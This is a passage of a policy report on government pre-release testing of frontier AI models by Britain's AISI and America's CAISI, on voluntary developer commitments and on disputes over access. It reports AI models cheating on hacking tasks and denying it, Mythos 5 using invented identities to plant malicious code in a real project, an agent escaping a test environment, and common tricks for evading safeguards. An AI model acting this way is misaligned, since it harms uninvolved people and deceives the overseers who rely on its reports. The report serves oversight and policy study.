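Nuclear power is the closest match to frontier AI in both the size of the possible harm and the number of firms. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls it the most direct parallel in its potential for catastrophe. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had 26 member companies, and only a handful of developers build the most capable AI models. Trout argues that these developers also share a reputation, so one company's carelessness could turn the public and governments against the whole industry.

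AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make INPO hard to copy. Nuclear operators faced limited competition, whereas AI developers compete intensely for customers and have more to gain from neglecting safety. Reactors sit on fixed sites and use a small number of known designs, while AI models change within months. The oil spill commission expected drilling companies to resist inspection by their rivals' staff because they had technical secrets to protect and feared breaking competition law, and AI developers have the same reasons to resist.

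Trout sees the beginnings of an INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up to work together on safety, but thinks it has "a very long way to go". Lawfare (2026) describes proposals in the United States for a federally supervised body modelled instead on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers. Google adopted the idea in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in July.

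A body of that kind would be more like the City's self-regulating organisations than like AISI, because a public authority would supervise it. AISI is part of the government, but it has no regulator like the NRC to turn to when a developer ignores its findings.

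## How pre-deployment testing of AI models works

In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI had early access, and its task was to find out whether the model was a big advance in hacking ability. People disagreed about that, but governments wanted an independent check.

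### The agreement, the model and the safeguards

A test starts with an agreement between the developer and a government body. In Britain that body is AISI, which is part of the science and technology department. In the United States it is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements provide for tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings.

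The developer then supplies a version of the model. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, while they train a model. Testing an early checkpoint gives the testers more time and the developer more chance to fix any problems the testers find, but customers will use a different and probably more capable version. Testing the finished model gives a more accurate result, but that result may come only days before the launch.

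The two sides also have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards in place. Safeguards include training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and software that blocks dangerous answers. Testers need the safeguards in place to find out how well they work. But if the model refuses to write malicious software, testers can't tell how effective that software would have been, which matters because a criminal might find a way around the refusal. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason.

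Testers also usually have little time, and may have to set up their equipment, run the tests and check surprising results while the developer prepares to launch. In its published account of the Mythos test, AISI does not say how long it had access or what state the safeguards were in. A reader would need both facts to judge how thorough the test was.

### Testing Mythos Preview's hacking abilities

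The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute sorts these tasks into four levels, from non-expert to expert. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

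Testers have to decide how much computing power a model may use on each attempt at a task. AISI measures this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on easier tasks and up to 50 million on harder ones.

Each capture-the-flag task tests one skill in isolation, but a real attack on a company may take dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

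An average of 22 steps means that Mythos Preview's seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps, a little past halfway. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves technology that controls industrial machinery. But it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

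AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In the tests, AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The simulations had no human defenders and little of the security software a real company might use, and AISI did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI planned to build simulations with active defences.

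Stephenson Harwood considers AISI well placed to compare models because AISI has run the same hacking tests since 2023. This is true of the easier tasks, where AISI's published results go back to models from November 2022. But AISI has had to keep writing harder tests as models improved, so its published comparison on the two harder levels starts with models from August 2025.

AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. A shared tool makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test, if the developer gives both groups access to the model.

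### Biology, autonomy and safeguards

AISI's account of Mythos Preview covers only hacking. CAISI's agreements also focus on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Testers cannot safely let a model help make a dangerous virus, so they need a substitute test. For example, they could describe a harmless laboratory experiment that failed, ask the model what went wrong, and compare its answer with those of trained biologists. A good answer would show that the model has useful knowledge, but a beginner given that answer might still be unable to do the laboratory work, so the test could exaggerate the danger.

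Tests of autonomy measure how much a model can do without human help. The Last Ones partly tests this, because the model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In other tests, a model might have to copy itself to another computer or finish a research project that would take a person several days.

Testers check safeguards by trying to get round them, for example by disguising a request for malicious software as a school exercise or splitting it into parts that look harmless. If a trick works, they can show the developer what they typed, and the developer can try to block it. Findings about a model's abilities are harder to act on. Anthropic could not simply remove Mythos Preview's skill at hacking, because much the same skill makes a model useful for finding and repairing weaknesses. A developer can instead restrict who uses the model, strengthen its safeguards or delay its release.

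### Reporting the results

The testers tell the developer what they find. Experts from other parts of the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The public learns much less. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total apparently also includes tests done after release. NIST's announcement contains no results from any of the evaluations.

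AISI was more open about Mythos Preview. It published the model's scores next to those of OpenAI's models and advised organisations to install security updates, control who can use their systems and keep detailed logs. This is useful even to companies that never use an Anthropic model.

If AISI publishes results for one model and not for another, outsiders can't tell whether the second model's test went badly, never took place or revealed something too dangerous to publish. Publishing everything would also be risky, because a full description of how to get round a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do it.

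### What developers have to do

No British law requires a developer to submit its models to AISI, wait for the results before a launch, fix the problems AISI finds or let AISI publish its findings. NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements mentions none of these duties. It refers to "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides what to fix. Developers may have promised more in private, but outsiders cannot hold them to unpublished terms.

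AISI also differs from all three British regulators in what it does with its findings. The Takeover Panel and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can rule that somebody has broken a code, and so could the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). AISI writes no binding rules and issues no rulings. Its figure of 73 per cent for Mythos Preview had no pass mark, and Anthropic did not have to act on it.

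Newspapers left the PCC, or threatened to, over adverse rulings. AISI has never been able to issue such rulings, so it is easier for developers to cooperate with AISI than it was for newspapers to cooperate with the PCC. A few years of cooperation with AISI are therefore weaker evidence that cooperation will last than the same number of years under the Panel. The nearest equivalent to an adverse ruling would be a finding serious enough to justify delaying a profitable launch.

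### The American order of June 2026

President Trump created a second American testing system with an order on 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). He told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

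The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was still building counted as a covered frontier model. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government could choose these partners together, to help improve the security of services such as power and water.

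Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and stay within the order's terms. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not require the developer to wait for a result or act on one. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

Some of those involved had wanted mandatory testing. David Sacks, who remained influential after leaving the White House, secured the voluntary approach and a shorter testing period, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

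CAISI has a minor role in this system. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work and only have to consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones. The new system is narrower because it measures only hacking ability. A model that is poor at hacking but very good at helping design biological weapons might never count as a covered frontier model.

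### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework for testing AI models' hacking ability was ready. The official did not immediately explain how the government would measure that ability or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through it with staff from leading technology companies. The government invited developers to take part but did not require them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

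Three unnamed people told Politico that the framework would apply to the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). They said it would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

The exemption is reasonable while open-weight models are clearly less capable than the best American ones, as they were at the time. It would be hard to defend if they caught up, because testing before release is especially important for a capable open-weight model. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and those people may be able to remove the safeguards.

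In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework, arguing that secrecy helps the biggest developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The White House had shown the framework to selected companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers, who could only guess at the rules.

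CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet published the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The answer matters a great deal to AISI, which briefly faced an American request of that kind in September.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed set of hacking tasks might help criminals. But the order describes only the measuring process as classified. Without revealing any test questions, the White House could publish the rules on which developers take part, how long access lasts and what happens after a worrying result.

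Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats rival companies equally or whether developers do what they agreed to. An advertiser, by contrast, can read the ASA's rulings to see how it treated a competitor.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a wider launch in July.

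These events show that the American government has other ways to pressure a developer. The order's promise about licences applies only to its own testing scheme and does not limit export controls. But both events took place before the agencies had finished the framework, so they are not evidence of what the framework requires. Conner wrote this article too, so his later use of the phrase "de facto" licensing is not independent support for it.

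Six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord covers how the companies supervise themselves, and outsiders would not learn what the August framework contains even if that supervision improved.

### What testing finds and what it misses

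AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This is probably the clearest benefit of testing, because the developer can fix a vulnerability before the public can exploit it. The number alone does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many of them developers fixed. Somebody also has to test the model again to confirm that a fix works, which is difficult if access ends at launch.

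A model's success in a test is better evidence of what it can do than its failure. Mythos Preview showed that it could take over The Last Ones by doing so. Its failure at Cooling Tower was less informative, because it might have succeeded with more attempts or better instructions. AISI found that the model's performance in the simulations was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. An attacker willing to pay for more computing power might therefore get further than AISI did. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that somebody is testing them.

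Results can also go out of date quickly. In May, about a month after the first test, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten.

The improvement from three to six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least that large would still appear in about 37 per cent of such comparisons. The result on Cooling Tower matters more, because no model had completed it before. A company that had concluded from the April result that its industrial systems were safe from Mythos Preview would have had to reconsider within weeks.

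AISI could discover this only because it had access to the newer version. Developers regularly update their models and connect them to new tools. A tool that lets a model run programs or search the internet may make it much more capable even if the model stays the same. A test before launch does not cover these later changes. CAISI's agreements allow for testing after release, which could help, but NIST mentioned no requirement to submit each update when it announced the agreements.

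Pre-deployment testing can also come too late, because a model can cause harm before its release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had escaped from a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Rozen does not say whether the models were already on sale, but neither incident involved a customer using a released product.

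Developers can also use a powerful model internally for months, such as to write software or do research. The June order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to partners, so there is no date to count from if the developer plans to keep the model to itself. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, which shows that developers can share them if they want to.

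## What AI developers have done when testing was optional

Since 2023, frontier developers have made three sets of public promises about outside testing: to the White House, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and at another in Seoul. None commits a company to giving the AI Security Institute (AISI) a model before release. So when Anthropic withheld a new model from AISI in September 2026, it did not clearly break these promises.

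### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to "internal and external red-teaming", in which their own staff and outsiders look for dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards. They also agreed to use "independent domain experts" for all major public releases and to publish reports on the tests. The commitments do not specify how long the experts should have or what a company should do if they find something alarming, nor do they include government access to any model.

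The commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any already released. They did not require a company to test a new model that was far better than its last one but slightly worse than a rival's. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

The Bletchley summit that November produced a statement on government testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). A UK government press release called it a "ground-breaking plan" agreed by countries and companies, but the statement is more cautious. It says tests should take place before and after a model's release, but the companies only "recognised the importance" of working with governments on them. It also makes each government responsible for seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI and Anthropic means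 the American government. Governments would plan to share results with other countries where it was safe and appropriate.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies went further in one respect by promising not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from others, and decide whether a model had crossed them.

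The Seoul text is weak on outside testing. AGORA's archived copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls for companies to consider external evaluations "as appropriate". These could come from independent evaluators, the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, or "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". AISI might count as an independent evaluator, but an American company could argue that AISI's role depended on Washington's approval. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks.

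### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that eventually signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside testers. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

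The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which joined a year after the first companies, came last with 13.

The results on government testing were much worse than the average suggests. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with a government. Both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) examine their models. They were also the only companies to show that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks.

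Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the 17 per cent figure matches the individual scores they report.

Some high scores meant little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of them got those marks because they had no models that produced either.

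The study measures disclosure better than it measures conduct. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would have scored zero for testing, but Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company had also acted against the commitment. The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own safety body, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies, but they may have been more careful before they made any promises.

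The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded seven developers on a wider range of safety practices in July 2025. No company got better than a C+, and two Chinese developers, Zhipu and DeepSeek, got an F. More recently, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the system cards (technical reports) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about their models. It assessed how open and checkable the reports were, not the models themselves.

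### The record, model by model

A company-wide grade does not show whether AISI's testers had a particular model before the public or other customers did, which is the detail that matters most to AISI.

| Date | Developer and model | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | First safety report came weeks after release |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | AISI had early access |
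| July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | AISI tested its hacking ability |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | AISI tested it without its hacking safeguards |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI had no access before release |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld from AISI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | AISI published results; date of access unclear |
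| December 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI published results; date of access unclear |
| 2026 | Zhipu, GLM-5.2; DeepSeek, V4-Pro | AISI tested the open versions |

Until September 2026 Anthropic had one of the best records on voluntary testing. A year earlier it said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions the public never saw, and internal security information. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that Anthropic changed its defences because of what the researchers found. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported AISI's hacking tests alongside its own, which suggests that AISI had the model before launch.

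Google's record is more disputed. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a first safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to say which outside bodies tested each model, and when. Google replied that it was keeping its promises.

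The Seoul text does not settle the argument. It calls for a risk assessment before a company deploys a model and for public transparency afterwards, but it does not set a deadline for publishing anything or specify whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment. The label made little practical difference to members of the public who could use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Google DeepMind has since signed a new research agreement with the AI Security Institute, though collaborating on research does not necessarily mean handing over every model.

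Some developers made only some of the promises. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral never signed the White House commitments, but both attended the Bletchley session and signed at Seoul. In May 2026 xAI also signed a testing agreement with CAISI. More companies had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These late joiners suggest the voluntary system can grow.

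### Chinese developers

No Chinese company or official is listed as a participant in the Bletchley testing session. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments six months later, but its home government is China's, so the commitments give AISI even less of a claim on its models than on American ones. DeepSeek was not among the first 16 signatories.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both companies' models anyway. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight, so AISI could download them without asking permission. It found that they were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

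AISI can test a model whose weights are published without the developer's consent. But the developer can still refuse testing before release, and after release criminals can download the model too. The shrinking gap between closed and open models makes testing closed ones more valuable, since a dangerous skill that AISI finds in an American closed model may be freely available within about half a year.

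### July to September 2026: the incident and Mythos 5.1

That July, AISI reported that it had tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

A more serious problem arose in another set of hacking tests. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of them involved Mythos 5. In one run, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it. Ticong reports that a human rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm.

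The incident embarrassed both organisations. AISI had switched off Anthropic's hacking safeguards and connected the model to the internet. In August Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some external hacking tests and tightened its monitoring.

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting AISI test it first. The news became public on 9 September. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Other companies were still giving AISI early access, and Anthropic gave no reason for the change, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

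Anthropic sold the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards for biology and hacking. AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the safeguards would have blocked much of what it wanted to measure, and its results would have come too late to change the launch.

### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security.

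A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with foreign partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The Bletchley statement partly supported this position, since it gave the lead to the country where the developer was based. But it also referred to governments working together, and it did not say that the home government should always go first.

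Reports then described AISI as having been denied access to the new models. Kelly counted Opus 5.5 as the second time in a month that Anthropic had refused access, but neither company had confirmed this when he published.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request. The Trump administration's broader position on AI safety also seemed to be shifting. Two days earlier, according to The Straits Times, its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Britain was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

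### What officials confirmed

Little of this is on the record. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) separates statements by named sources from the rest. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic.

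The evidence for the request comes from unnamed officials, including the American who explained it to Politico and a British official who confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Their governments had different interests in the story, so the request almost certainly happened. But Stan notes that both companies refused to comment and that the White House did not answer reporters' questions. It is unclear when the White House first made the request.

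The withdrawal is less certain. Reuters and Butcher both relied on the Telegraph, so their reports do not independently confirm it. OpenAI, Anthropic and President Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The length of the interruption is uncertain too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, the exact time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1, and the first reports of that came 32 days before the news of the reversal. If AISI never received Mythos 5.1, the interruption never ended for that model.

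### Testing after the dispute

AISI kept publishing research about American models. On 29 September, in the middle of the dispute, Constantin (2026) reported AISI's results for an OpenAI model in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other programs rely on. GPT-6 Astra did this in simulated open-source projects, where the attacks could not affect anyone outside the test.

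AISI published its study of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), on 23 October. The researchers recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model had attacked. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results. A body afraid of losing Anthropic's cooperation might have delayed or softened such a report.

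A test of a model released after the dispute came on 1 December. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately left a way in, so a model had to find a weakness that the designers had missed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be as low as about 74 per cent, which would still be alarming.

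AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's hacking safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot turn these off, so OpenAI must have helped, which supports the Telegraph's report that AISI had regained access. But AISI does not say in its summary whether it had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch.

AISI does not appear to have published results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, though it may have tested them privately. Its cooperation with OpenAI seems to have continued or resumed, but the public evidence since September of its cooperation with Anthropic concerns an older model.

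### A different kind of interruption

Northern & Shell left the Press Complaints Commission in 2011 because it had decided it was better off outside. The newspapers that threatened to leave did so after losing rulings. Autumn 2026 looks different because the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic came from their own government. Both were asked to do the same thing, and neither had publicly complained about AISI.

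Anthropic may have had another reason for withholding Mythos 5.1. It did so only weeks after AISI had exposed the behaviour of Mythos 5, and about two weeks before anyone reported a White House request. Ticong points out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations too, yet AISI could still test it. Anthropic's pause on some external tests might also have contributed.

The American government is still the more likely cause. The senior official said that reviewing models first had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That would cover Mythos 5.1, though it fits badly with AISI's access to Mythos 5. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic also published its own finding that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. That is not as good as letting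 AISI check, but a company trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to publish it.

If the American government was responsible, AISI has a weakness that the older British regulators lacked. A London bank could not use a request from Washington as an excuse to ignore the Takeover Panel's rules. Kershaw argued that a self-regulator needs to be the only authority in its field, and AISI is not. It can do good work and satisfy every company, and still lose access because of a decision that neither it nor the companies had much say in.

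The quick reversal is mildly encouraging. It suggests that the British government could persuade the White House to back down, or that the White House did not care much about the request. It is weak evidence about the companies, which stopped sharing models when their government objected and apparently resumed when it relented.

### No known finding has stopped a launch

A harder test of cooperation would be a finding by AISI that called for delaying or canceling a profitable release. There is no public record of such a finding. The nearest cases involved the companies' own judgment or pressure from the American government.

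In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much, and gave it only to a limited group of partners for defensive work. This probably cost Anthropic sales, so it shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a valuable model. But Anthropic presented the decision as its own, so the decision is not evidence that the company would hold back a model because a government tester asked.

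OpenAI faced a similar choice over GPT-6 Astra. In August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking under its own safety framework. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a private testing company, also examined the model. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that attackers who used the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", although no fully hardened targets were breached in testing.

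OpenAI released Astra, which may have been reasonable, since safeguards can make a capable model much harder to misuse. But OpenAI itself had set the threshold, run the tests that raised concern and judged whether its safeguards were good enough, as the Seoul commitments allow.

The American government affected launches in June through its export controls on Anthropic's models and its request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, but unlike AISI, it has real power over the companies.

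AISI's unfavourable findings have done developers little harm. Reports that a model cheats or attacks strangers are embarrassing, but AISI did not call on developers to withdraw the models. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, advice meant for potential victims rather than OpenAI. Some customers may even see a top score in a hacking test as a reason to choose a model.

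A developer may have quietly postponed a launch after a private warning from AISI, but outsiders would probably never learn of it. Anthropic has described a smaller step, repairing defences that government testers had broken. Such repairs are cheap and improve the product, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if AISI asked it to wait three months while a rival launched.

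## What a developer gains from testing and loses by refusing

A developer that refuses to let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test a model can still launch it, and AISI cannot fine the company. Whether developers take part therefore depends on whether they gain more from a test than they lose, and on whether anyone else will penalise a refusal.

### What a test is worth

Expert security testing is the gain with the best evidence. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, and Anthropic has repaired defences that government testers broke. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical staff into government, although it pays less than private companies. But they also note growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. OpenAI had a private company, Irregular, examine GPT-6 Astra. A developer that can get a similar test elsewhere loses less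 by refusing AISI.

Governments may also know things about hackers that no company could find out alone, and the American testing agreements allow for classified work. No published case shows a developer learning a secret this way, though neither side would probably publicise one. Access to officials is a benefit that is easier to document. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited the White House in the week before the White House announced that its hacking tests were ready. Rozen reports that he discussed details of the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models. A company that gets such a meeting can argue for tests that suit it.

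A government test ought to help a developer sell its model, since a hospital or bank can't easily check the model's safety itself, but there is no good evidence that customers prefer tested models. Anthropic presumably saw some value in AISI's results, since it printed them in its report on Claude Opus 5. But AISI does not certify that a model is safe, and any credibility its tests provide could disappear quickly. Kershaw argues that when outsiders know much less than the industry, a visible failure can discredit a self-regulator that did nothing wrong. AISI would face the same problem if a model it had tested caused an accident, even though it is not a self-regulator.

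Political goodwill may be worth more. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and audits. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the United States would now keep to self-regulation for major developers. A company hoping to avoid a law would want that, but the administration had already chosen voluntary testing in June, so the accord may have made no difference to that policy.

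Companies can also benefit from this goodwill without earning it. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed the accord, but neither company signed. If the accord helps to prevent a law, Microsoft and Amazon will benefit as much as the companies that signed.

### What a test costs

The most obvious drawback of testing is delay. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September 2026, and if either had waited three weeks, it would have been selling an old model against its rival's new one. Developers sometimes accept delays. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). But OpenAI could decide when to end that delay, whereas a company waiting for government testers has less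 control.

Testers also learn things that a developer would rather keep private. Rivals could learn about an upcoming model from a leaked test score, and criminals could use a leaked method of getting round the safeguards. AISI does not appear to have leaked either. The accident during AISI's July tests of Mythos 5 did Anthropic more concrete harm, because AISI had set up the test that led to Anthropic's model attacking a real project.

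Unfavourable findings have done developers little commercial harm so far, but they could matter more in court. If a company launched a model despite a warning from AISI, anyone the model later harmed could use the warning as evidence that the company had known of the danger. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had already received an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. A cautious lawyer might prefer that no damaging test report existed, although refusing a test could also look bad in court.

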